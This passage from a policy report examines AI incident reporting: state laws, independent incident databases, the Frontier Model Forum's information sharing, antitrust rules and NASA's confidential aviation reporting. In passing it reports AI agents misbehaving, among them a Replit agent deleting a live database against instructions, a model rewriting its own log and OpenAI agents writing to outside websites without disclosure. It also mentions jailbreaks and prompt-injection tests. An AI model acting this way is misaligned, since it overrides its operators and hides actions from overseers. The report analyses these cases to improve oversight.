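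New York avoids most of this problem by requiring developers that follow a federal standard to send the state a copy of each report when they send it to federal authorities. The state would then notice if the reports stopped, and it would have the information it needed to take over, though it will still need enough staff to read the copies. Sending a copy adds very little work for companies because the report already exists. California's legislature could add the same requirement.

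### Near misses and candor

According to Hoefer, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that reporting rules cover near misses and encourage candid, early reports. There are precedents in other fields. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* notes that international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, and that the Basel II banking framework treats near-miss data as an input to risk management.

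Covering near misses would close the largest gap in these laws. The state laws could add stolen weights and unauthorized actions that hurt nobody, and the EU could add the altered log. The objection is that this would create extra work for a small office. A state could start with a short list of near misses that are always reportable, such as a model taking unauthorized action on an outside computer system, and extend it as the office gained staff. New York may not need a new law for this, because its office can consider additional reporting requirements when it writes regulations.

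Getting companies to report candidly is harder. The two states penalize companies for failing to report an incident, not for having one, which should encourage reporting. But a large developer can be liable for breaking its own published safety framework, and an honest account of an incident might show that it did. In New York, the office must consider sending reports to the attorney general, who brings the cases. The reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, but neither act bars the attorney general from using them as evidence. A company's lawyers would probably advise it to report on time and include as little as possible. The form makes this easy because it requires only a date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model.

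A state could promise not to use a report against the company that filed it, unless the company had acted recklessly or hidden something. This would make some violations harder to punish, but it is probably worth it for incidents that serve as early warnings but have not hurt anyone, because the attorney general would otherwise be unlikely to learn of them.

### How 24 countries compare

Few countries have a complete reporting system, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The study, led by researchers from two Beijing institutions and the University of Cambridge, used public evidence up to August 31, 2026, to place 24 countries in five tiers.

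| Tier | What a country needs for incident reporting |
|---|---|
| S | An official channel, a legal duty, arrangements for sharing information and a published record of handling specific incidents, plus either coverage of near misses or official responses to incidents in public databases |
| A | An official channel, a legal duty and a published record of handling specific incidents |
| B | A channel, a duty or sharing arrangements; or both a handling record and official responses |
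| C | A handling record or official responses |
| D | None of these |

Only about a quarter of the countries (roughly six) reached one of the top two tiers. About two-thirds did so for identifying and monitoring risks, and around 40% for responding to incidents and learning from them. Governments seem to have found it easier to publish risk assessments than to set up an office that companies must report to.

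The criteria sensibly give more credit for handling incidents than for passing a law. If California were a country, it would be in Tier B, because it has a reporting channel and a reporting duty but no published record of handling an incident. Its first annual summary might not change that, since the law requires it to be anonymous and the study looked for records of specific incidents. An office that handled reports well but kept them secret would look the same in this comparison as one that did nothing.

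The study also marked a country "no" whenever researchers found no public evidence, so it probably underrates governments that publish little. It did not measure how many analysts an office has or how quickly they work, so a country with a channel, a legal duty and one well-documented case would be in Tier A even if its office had read no other reports.

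## AI incident databases run outside national governments

California and New York exempt companies' incident reports from public records requests, so people who want to look up an AI incident have to use a public database. At least five such databases are run outside national governments. They kept operating while US agencies lost staff and money, but their operators learn about most harms from the news and can't make companies answer questions.

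### Who runs them and how they choose records

The AI Incident Database is the oldest of the five. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include many technology companies, launched it and modeled it on aviation accident records and the CVE list, according to its *When AI Systems Fail*. Another nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. Anyone can submit a news story or other document, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. Their main test, according to Atherton and McGregor, is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The editors record allegations without judging whether they are true.

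In the OECD's monitor, language models from OpenAI make these decisions instead of editors.

The AIAAIC repository covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Members of the public can submit reports, which reviewers check against the repository's criteria.

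The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label each record in the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity, but collects no records itself. Simon Mylius built the first version as a fellow at GovAI, as he describes in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025).

The newest of the five covers only AI agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gathered 602 candidate records from 17 kinds of source and merged the duplicates, which left 487. Each has a link to a source and a supporting quotation.

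| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC repository | MIT tracker | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Responsible AI Collaborative | OECD | Independent project | MIT AI Risk Initiative, with the company Arcola AI | Researchers at the software company Anaconda |
| Known funding | Grants, donations, corporate sponsors | OECD, with support from the McGovern Foundation | Paying members, at least in the past | A grant for one contributor's work | Apparently the researchers' employer |
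| Source of reports | Public submissions and editors' research, mostly news | News from Event Registry | Public sources and submissions | AI Incident Database | Security advisories, researchers, news, other databases |
| Who selects | Editors | Language models | Reviewers | Nobody; it labels existing records | A curator, with a second reviewer |
| Size | Numbers up to 1,828 in November 2026 | 19,565 in December 2026 | More than 1,000 at an old count | About 1,600 | 487 in September 2026 |
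| Growth | 148 incidents from May to July 2026 | About 30 a day | Unclear | Depends on the AI Incident Database | Too new to judge |
| Copying | Complete download | Public to read, but outside news stays under copyright | Public spreadsheet that users may copy | Online charts | Full copy with the paper, permanent archive planned |

The OECD's list is more than ten times as long as the AI Incident Database's, partly because it includes hazards and no editor screens them. The OECD's public page, *AIM*, has entries for December 1, 2026, on a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could make asset prices collapse and on a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data center in orbit. An editor at the AI Incident Database would probably reject both because nothing has happened yet.

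### How many independent sources there are

Some of the five databases reuse records from others, so an incident that appears in all five has not necessarily been confirmed by five organizations. The MIT tracker relabels the AI Incident Database's records, so it adds no confirmation. Some of its labels also appear on the AI Incident Database's website, so the same judgment can appear in two places. The Agent Incident Registry used other incident databases as one of its sources and relied on the AI Incident Database's English summaries for some events in other countries.

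The other three collect incidents separately, but largely from the same news reports. If a newspaper reported the forty illnesses at the water utility but named the wrong vendor, the OECD's software could copy the mistake within a few days, and editors at the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC could copy it within weeks. The MIT tracker would then inherit it.

Overlapping sources also make it hard to estimate how many incidents everyone has missed. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch:

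*estimated total = (first catch × second catch) ÷ fish caught both times*

If two databases each held 100 incidents and had 50 in common, the formula would give a total of 200. But the formula works only if being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. When both draw on the same newspapers, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. An incident that no journalist covered has almost no chance of appearing in either. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about their own sources and don't try to estimate a total.

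Their registry is the most independent of the five on security flaws. Of its 487 records, 285 describe responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities or attacks that researchers demonstrated, many of which never made the news. Only five of those 285 involved actual harm. The registry also relies heavily on a few publishers. A single security research website was the first source for 75 of the 336 records in its main analysis, which covers generative AI agents that took some action themselves.

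### One event in several records

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The AI Incident Database lists this as Incident 1152, and the Agent Incident Registry lists it as AIR-2025-0061. The AI Incident Database gives a short neutral description and uses standard fields to identify the system, its developer, its deployer and the harmed party. The registry classifies how the failure happened. It codes the agent as semi-autonomous because the agent issued several consequential commands without asking for approval each time, and it counts the data loss as real harm.

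That coding would help someone decide which commands an agent should need permission for. But Kumar's team marked the field for the agent's access to its tools "unknown" in all 487 records because the available sources did not establish it.

The OECD's monitor groups reports automatically, which can put one event in two records or combine unrelated events in one. On December 1, 2026, it created a record of an AI-assisted attack on Canadian government networks that compromised 125,000 documents. A second record from the same day combined that attack with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, all reports of the Canadian breach would share one incident number, and the test would be left out.

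The monitor also created an incident record that day when New Mexico sued xAI over sexual images of children that its chatbot Grok allegedly generated. The AI Incident Database would instead add the lawsuit to any existing record of the same harm. A researcher who counted Grok incidents in both databases could therefore get different totals even if both drew on the same news reports.

### Why rising counts do not measure rising risk

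The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to figures from Stanford University's AI Index that the consultancy RockCyber cites. That is a rise of 55%, but it doesn't show that AI became 55% more dangerous. The count depends on three quantities:

*recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms recorded*

Suppose AI use doubled, the share of harms recorded rose by a quarter, and each use became 38% less likely to cause harm. The number of recorded incidents would still rise by 55%, because 2 × 1.25 × 0.62 = 1.55. The real figures are unknown, and other combinations would produce the same increase, including some in which AI became more dangerous.

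Journalists influence the share of incidents that gets recorded. They are more likely to cover a robotaxi that hits a pedestrian than a benefits system that quietly underpays a thousand people. Forty people falling ill at the water utility would be a national story, but the first utility's near miss would probably never reach a reporter. Daniel Atherton, the AI Incident Database's lead editor, told TIME that all the world's reporting was "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI.

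Editors also influence what the database records. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that he noticed reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo and then worked backward through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added to the database from May to July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. This work improves the database, since few readers abroad would otherwise have heard of these cases, but a chart of incidents by country would make Kosovo look unusually dangerous. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021, so the date an incident enters the database is a poor guide to when it happened.

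The OECD partly corrects for this by also showing incidents as a share of all AI news, which has fallen even as incidents seem to get more attention. This accounts for the growth in AI coverage but doesn't measure harm per use. If newspapers published twice as many stories about AI companies' stock prices, the share of incidents would fall without anyone becoming safer.

Readers often overlook these limits. In an example from *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline cited a "study" for the claim that such fraud was "on an industrial scale".

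### Testing the data against mandatory reports

That 2026 paper, whose contributors include the database's founder, Sean McGregor, also tested how well news-based records track actual incidents. It used self-driving car collisions because no other kind of AI incident has such a good official record to compare with. California requires companies that test the cars to report every collision within ten days and to disclose how many miles the cars drive.

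The AI Incident Database's monthly counts of self-driving incidents matched California's collision reports very poorly. California received as many as 22 reports in a month, while the database never had more than four incidents in any month. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match. Allowing for late news reports raised it only to 0.20.

The researchers then used each series separately to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "rare occurrence". The two agreed for 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa gives the improvement over chance as a share of the largest improvement possible:

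*(15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.06*

Some of this mismatch is expected. The official record includes minor collisions by companies testing in one state, whereas the database covers the whole world and mostly contains events that journalists found interesting. A low correlation therefore means that the number of records in the database can't substitute for a crash rate, but it doesn't mean that the records are wrong.

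From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of incidents stayed flat while the rate per million miles fell, though the fall was small enough to be chance. Without mileage as a denominator, a reader could not have told whether the cars were getting safer or the risk was unchanged.

The researchers had more success when they read the individual reports. They could see when Waymo and Cruise started driving in California and when Cruise stopped, all of which changed the amount of risk on the roads. They argue that a panel of experts could use the databases this way for other technologies. That is plausible, but the researchers already knew the history of the industry, so this was an easy test. A harder test would give the reports to people who didn't know the outcome and compare their conclusions with official data.

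They also applied their method to 296 deepfake incidents, for which no official record exists. After adjusting for public attention and the popularity of deepfake software, they found that risk had jumped in March 2022, a year before the raw count surged. They estimated the software's popularity from how many people had bookmarked it on GitHub, which roughly indicates how many people used it but does not show why they used it.

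### What researchers have learned

The databases have been most useful for finding kinds of failure that others had overlooked. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests that all involve an attacker hiding instructions in something an AI agent reads. The registry has 92 records of agents and other autonomous systems failing with no attacker involved, and 87 of those failures caused real harm. A company that relied only on InjecAgent would not have tested for failures like Replit's or the water agent's. The bias in the registry's sample matters little here because a few well-documented cases are enough to show such a gap.

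The bias strongly affects percentages. In the registry's main analysis, 24% of records involved real harm, but the figure rises to 40% without the ten websites that supplied the most records. Real harm also appears in 54% of records of fully autonomous agents and only 8% of those of simple assistants. Researchers looking for flaws supplied most of the assistant records but only a minority of the autonomous ones, so this difference doesn't prove that autonomy is dangerous.

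Public records contain little about how anyone fixed a problem. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found that only 48 (5%) had a tagged response from a developer, deployer or anyone else, though some companies may have acted without telling the press. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) used AIAAIC's records to classify privacy and ethical incidents and the circumstances that contributed to them. A company can use such a list to decide what to check for, but not to determine which problem is most common.

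Even severity is hard to judge from news reports. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small trial in which two reviewers independently rated the harm in ten incidents. Their agreement scored 0.31, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Several language models' ratings matched the reviewers' final consensus at least as well as the reviewers' initial ratings had matched each other. This suggests that automated labeling can save labor without much loss of quality, though the reviewers' initial agreement is a low standard and ten incidents are too few to settle the question. The inspector general's specialists had the same difficulty with software flaws, and rarely gave the same flaw identical sets of ratings.

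### The evidence that investigators need

News reports almost never explain why an agent failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into three groups: how developers built the system, the conditions it was working in, and errors in how it understood or carried out the task. Several causes can combine, as they might have at the water utility.

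| Possible cause of the overdose | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| The developer's update changed how the model reads numbers | Training and update records, and access to the old and new versions |
| The sensor's software started sending readings in a different unit | Details of the tool and a copy of what it sent |
| The agent received a correct reading but misunderstood it | The activity log, including the agent's written reasoning |

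An accurate newspaper report that an AI system had overdosed the water could still leave all three explanations open. The remedies differ, because the developer would have to fix the first problem and the sensor's supplier the second. The developer, the vendor and the utility hold the evidence, and much of it may be confidential. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that companies keep such records and give them to investigators on request.

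Even a company with full access to its own system may struggle to find the cause of an incident. When an OpenAI update in April 2025 made ChatGPT excessively flattering, the company could not immediately tell which change was responsible. It suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. An outside editor working from news stories would have had little chance of identifying the cause.

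### How durable the databases are

The AI Incident Database has survived a change of operator, but its finances are fragile. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) wrote in January that the database had always had a tight budget and that traffic had just outgrown its free hosting. Open Philanthropy once gave the Collaborative $100,000 to help maintain it, and the Mozilla Foundation has also provided support. But McGregor doubts that philanthropy is well suited to routine maintenance, and has turned to companies that help others manage AI risk and comply with rules. The first sponsors, led by Trustible, joined for a one-year trial.

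Sponsors get early access to the data and "direct input into the development of the database". This could create a conflict of interest, because companies that sell AI compliance services benefit when AI looks risky. The Agent Incident Registry's creators acknowledge a similar conflict, because their employer sells security products for agents. Neither conflict proves that the records are biased, and both projects publish selection rules that help outsiders check.

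The AI Incident Database also depends on a few people. Atherton is its lead editor, writes its quarterly roundups and did the Kosovo research himself. The database would lose a great deal of knowledge if he left. The detailed guide that he and McGregor revised in October 2026 would help a successor, who would still have to do the reading. Volunteers have helped with the work, but an organization can't require them to clear a backlog.

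The OECD has permanent staff and a much larger budget, which should protect its monitor from a single grant running out. But its member governments provide most of that budget, and a large member could withhold money or press for other priorities. The monitor also depends on outside companies for its news, computing and language models. If OpenAI retired the models the monitor uses, their replacements might classify events differently and change the count. The OECD made a similar switch in November 2024, when it replaced an older system that identified the type of harm with only 57% accuracy. It is reclassifying its earlier records, and comparisons across that date are unreliable until it finishes.

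Copying a database is the easiest way to protect the work already done. Anyone can download the whole AI Incident Database, and its software is open source, so another group could restart it if the Collaborative closed. AIAAIC's spreadsheet is also easy to copy. A successor to the OECD's monitor would be harder to set up, because the OECD cannot grant rights to the news articles it displays. But a copy receives no new entries, and the CVE list would also have stopped growing if MITRE's contract had lapsed. The MIT tracker would stop growing if the AI Incident Database did.

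### What they kept doing, and what they cannot do

The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC have both kept operating through two changes of US president. The AI Incident Database added 109 incident numbers from February to April 2026, a period that included most of the 76-day DHS shutdown. It performs intake, identification and some enrichment without needing an appropriation or a confirmed director.

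Independence also lets it record harms that a government might prefer to leave out. Its 2026 entries include the deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school, which reportedly involved AI targeting, and wrongful arrests after American police relied on facial recognition. A federal office that answered to the president might have hesitated to publish the strike.

A private database cannot require a company to keep its logs, hand over a model for testing or withdraw a faulty update. AIAAIC promises to handle reports in strict confidence, but it can't protect an employee from dismissal or a company from a lawsuit. None of the five databases has the authority to convene the vendor, the developer and the utilities during an emergency.

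In late October 2026, AI agents run by the safety-testing company Trajectory Labs tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research organization. Epoch AI published an account on November 15, and the AI Incident Database soon had an entry about it on its home page. Epoch AI had not verified which models were involved and did not name them, so a company reading the entry could not tell whether it was using the same ones. The database's editors could ask Trajectory Labs to identify the models but, unlike an investigator with legal powers, could not require it to answer.

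## Sharing between AI companies and confidential reporting to a third party

Companies that won't report incidents to a public database may still be willing to warn each other privately, or to tell a neutral third party that promises not to name them. Since 2025, the largest AI developers have had an agreement to warn each other. American aviation has relied on such a third party for half a century, but AI does not seem to have an equivalent yet.

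### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share three categories of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
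| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
| Threats | Groups trying to break into or manipulate a model, and their methods |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously |

A May 2026 issue brief from the Forum, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine purposes for which members may use shared information. All concern safety or security, and they include improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents. A member that learned how to jailbreak a rival's model could try the method on its own model but not use it in a sales pitch.

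The agreement covers incidents only indirectly. A developer whose model rewrote a log could describe the behavior as a weakness or as a sign of autonomy. The water agent's error fits less well, because the Frontier Model Forum limits sharing to the most serious risks that are distinctive to frontier AI, and misreading a sensor is an ordinary malfunction. The Forum also said in slides for NIST's May workshop that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting.

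Little is known about how much members share. The Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and the May brief credits the agreement with "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither gives a count or an example of one member fixing a flaw because another had warned it. The text of the agreement isn't public either, as the comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out, so outsiders can't tell how the Forum would enforce it.

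The best outside evidence is a Bloomberg report from April 2026, which the International Center for Law & Economics cites. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to help detect distillation attacks on their models. This is weak evidence that they would also tell each other about their own mistakes, because all three companies are victims of these attacks and have little to be embarrassed about.

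### The proposed ISAC for AI

The 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis center. The plan assigned the work to DHS, the Commerce Department's AI standards center and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, who then ran CISA's cybersecurity division, said the center was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and that he didn't know when it would be ready (Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026)). In November the White House task force was still discussing how AI developers and infrastructure operators should share information, so the center had probably not taken on that role.

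The plan doesn't say who would pay. Federal money could disappear, as it did for the Multi-State ISAC, and fees could drive away small members. The center would also deal with threats to AI security, so it might again leave out the water agent, which nobody attacked.

*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's center (IT-ISAC), argues for using the existing centers instead. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in that answer, but a water utility would probably pay more attention to a center it already knows. However, one faulty model can affect hospitals, banks and utilities in the same week. Each sector's center might see only a few cases, and someone would have to connect them.

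### Systems that developers set up in 2026

On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Eleven days later it published its disclosure framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Public reports like these reach small developers and customers that the Forum's agreement leaves out. But OpenAI decides what to publish, and it acknowledged this episode only after outsiders found it.

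Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to start a joint body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as The Information first reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies modeled it on FINRA, which polices US stockbrokers, but FINRA answers to a federal regulator and most brokers have to join. The AI companies wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Without that oversight, the new body would not depend on government capacity, but a company that disliked a ruling could presumably leave.

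### Two companies with the same flaw

Suppose companies A and B sell similar AI agents, and every year each company finds one failure the other missed. Reporting the failure to the other company costs the reporter $3 million in legal work, bad publicity and lost sales. It saves the recipient $10 million, because the recipient can fix the same failure before it causes an accident.

| | B shares | B stays silent |
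|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | Each gains $7 million | A loses $3 million, B gains $10 million |
| **A stays silent** | A gains $10 million, B loses $3 million | Neither gains anything |

A is $3 million better off staying silent whatever B does, and so is B whatever A does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both stay silent even though each would gain $7 million if both shared.

Reciprocity can solve it. Suppose each company shares until the other hides something and then stops for good. If *p* is the chance that the relationship lasts another year, a company that always shares can expect 7 ÷ (1 − *p*) million dollars in total, while one that hides its first failure gets $10 million once. Sharing is worthwhile if

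*7 ÷ (1 − p) ≥ 10, or p ≥ 0.3*

Large developers expect to compete for years, so they should pass this test easily. But B can stop sharing only if it learns that A hid something, and the wiki episode shows that a company can keep an incident quiet for a while. Reciprocity also requires both sides to have something to offer. If B is a small company whose findings are worth only $2 million a year to A, A loses $1 million a year by sharing, even if B always shares in return. This could help explain why the Forum at first limited sharing to its six members, all large companies.

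Anonymity lowers the cost of reporting. If it saved A $2 million in bad publicity, *p* would have to be only 0.1. But if nobody knows who reported, nobody can tell who stayed silent, so anonymity weakens reciprocity. A third party can preserve both anonymity and reciprocity by tracking each company's contributions without revealing who wrote which report. Legal protection also lowers the cost, without hiding anyone's identity, but it doesn't prevent embarrassment.

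Membership rules can also change whether a company reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers put down a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. If A had a one-in-four chance of getting caught hiding a failure, it would need to have at least $12 million at stake for the expected loss from silence to match the $3 million cost of reporting (0.25 × 12 = 3). A $12 million deposit is small for Google but could shut out a startup.

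The example leaves out one reason to share that doesn't depend on rules. If an accident at B would cost A $4 million in lost public trust, A should warn B even if it gets nothing in return. Airlines are in this position, because a crash can frighten passengers away from every carrier. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, made the same comparison in September 2026 when he defended his company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google.

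### Antitrust law

Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit competition. Explaining a jailbreak to a competitor is very different from fixing prices. An agreement between two companies to hold back their models until both have fixed the flaw is riskier, because it delays products that customers want. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

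In the last weeks of the Biden administration, the federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines for companies working with competitors and did not replace them, as CEI, a free-market advocacy group, complained. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the agencies asked the public for ideas for new guidelines in February 2026.

AI companies disagree about how much antitrust uncertainty matters. Anthropic has said clearer rules would help determine whether labs can work together on safety standards, while Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver. The effect of the uncertainty may depend on what companies share. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released ones, and the International Center for Law & Economics suggests that antitrust concerns may limit work on unreleased systems. If so, the uncertainty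 affects some of the most useful information, because Anthropic's October disclosures concerned models that were being tested.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would exempt good-faith sharing about serious AI security risks. These include loss of control and disruption of critical infrastructure, and the bill does not require an attacker, so the water agent's vendor and developer could probably share information with other companies. The exemption would cover agreements made through the Forum, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office. Schnabel, whose Law Reform Institute endorsed the bill, also argued for it with a co-author in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026).

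A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and essentially only for security. Recipients would need internal controls to stop their staff from using the information for anything else. These conditions make it harder to disguise a cartel as a safety project, but they also give a cautious lawyer reasons to advise against sharing.

The bill's prospects are unclear. Claims Journal cited a person who said it was now part of the annual defense bill. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured the exemption earlier in the year, before further negotiations. A much more controversial part of the bill would let companies agree to delay or limit AI models if they notified the Justice Department first. When AI companies asked for a broad exemption that would allow a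 coordinated slowdown, the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Congress could pass only the part about sharing information.

### Lawsuits

An antitrust exemption would not protect a developer from lawsuits by the forty people who fell ill. Their lawyers could demand copies of anything the developer had sent to the Forum, and those messages would show what it knew and when. The messages could also show that it had known enough to start New York's 72-hour reporting period. The Forum's May brief warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report.

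The Forum has a point, but a company shouldn't be able to escape a reporting duty by telling its competitors first. A better rule would keep the duty to report the incident and bar plaintiffs and regulators from using the warning to competitors as evidence. The 2015 information-sharing law gives some similar protection for cyber threats. But the government has been reducing legal protections for infrastructure operators. DHS has replaced the partnership council it closed in 2025, but the new charter omits the protections that companies valued most, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

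### Who is left out

The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers, but it has not announced a way for small developers, businesses that use AI or the public to receive its members' warnings. These groups also have information that the members lack. Matias and Zhang point out that by early 2026 people had published and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and that half of those downloaded could operate in unconstrained environments. In June, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, there might be no Forum member with logs to examine or a service to shut off.

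The Forum says that near misses generally belong in voluntary channels, because broad reporting duties could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. The NVD's backlog suggests that this is a real danger. But if near misses are reported only to a private group, six companies learn from them, and everyone else does only if the lessons are shared more widely. GovAI wants reporting rules to ensure that lessons reach the whole industry. It notes that California officials judged that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require developers to routinely share lessons with each other.

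### How NASA handles a pilot's report

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program the next year. Many pilots did not want to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA took over receiving the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has worked in much the same way since:

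1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes what happened. The form has a separate strip for the person's name and contact details.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and look for urgent hazards. They may call the reporter to ask for more detail.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter, who then has the only proof of having filed.
4. Analysts remove other identifying details and add selected reports to a public database.
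5. If they find a hazard, they send an alert to the FAA or another organization that can fix it. NASA can't order anyone to act.

A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using these reports to punish anyone, except for information about accidents and crimes. NASA does not keep reports of accidents or crimes confidential, and it forwards them to the authorities.

Reporters also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as radar data, it can still record the violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the pilot filed a report within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional and can't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years. In the two-company example, protection could only reduce the downside of reporting, whereas a pilot who has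 just broken a rule gains something by filing. That incentive is probably a large part of why people file so many reports.

NASA has received two million reports since 1975, an average of about 40,000 a year, and in recent years the number has been closer to 100,000. Its analysts read every report but analyze only some in depth. If reports grew faster than funding, NASA would have to analyze a smaller share in depth.

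The FAA provides most of the funding for NASA's confidential reporting program. Pilots' candor depends on their reports going to NASA rather than to the FAA, which enforces the rules. That separation protects a pilot's name but not the program's budget. If the FAA had to cut spending or lost interest, it could shrink the program without ever asking to see a confidential report.

### How well this would suit AI

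Reports of AI incidents are harder to anonymize than reports from pilots. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a name and flight number usually hides who wrote a report, but it has only a handful of frontier developers. Suppose an engineer reports that a model rewrote its own log during a long training run. If only two companies were training such a model that month, a reader has an even chance of guessing the right one, and one detail about the model could identify the company. Perhaps only three people there knew about the log. The analysts could remove the details, but then other developers might not learn enough to check their own models.

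Anonymity also protects an AI system's users less than it protects pilots. If NASA sent the water agent's vendor an alert about an excessive chlorine order, the vendor could search its logs and identify the utility within minutes. A neutral recipient could hold the alert until several utilities had reported the same problem, but the delay would be dangerous if the next utility affected had nobody on shift.

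The immunity would also be hard to copy. The FAA can waive penalties because it licenses pilots, but the federal government has no comparable penalty to waive for most AI incidents. California and New York could waive their own fines, but not a lawsuit by an injured customer. For large developers, legal protection for named reports therefore looks more promising than anonymity. GovAI has proposed testing a similar idea, safe harbors for early, candid reports.

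The aviation model seems better suited to people who use AI at work. There are tens of thousands of US water systems, and far more hospitals, schools and small businesses, so the public or another utility would find it much harder to identify a night operator at a water system than an engineer at a frontier developer. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) favors combining different kinds of reporting, which could mean a legal duty to report for developers and a confidential channel for everyone else. In July 2026 Senator Warner introduced a bill to create a voluntary reporting system for AI safety incidents (Tech Policy Press, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

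Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wants to try something similar across borders. In October 2026 he told leaders from 22 countries and the European Commission that users encounter serious failures and near misses that existing rules may not cover. He cited aviation and proposed a pilot in which interested countries would agree on incident categories and test ways to exchange reports securely (AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026)). Pooling reports from many countries would make it harder to identify a hospital or a utility, but not much harder to identify a frontier developer, because most of them are in the United States or China.

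## Which designs would survive the same failures

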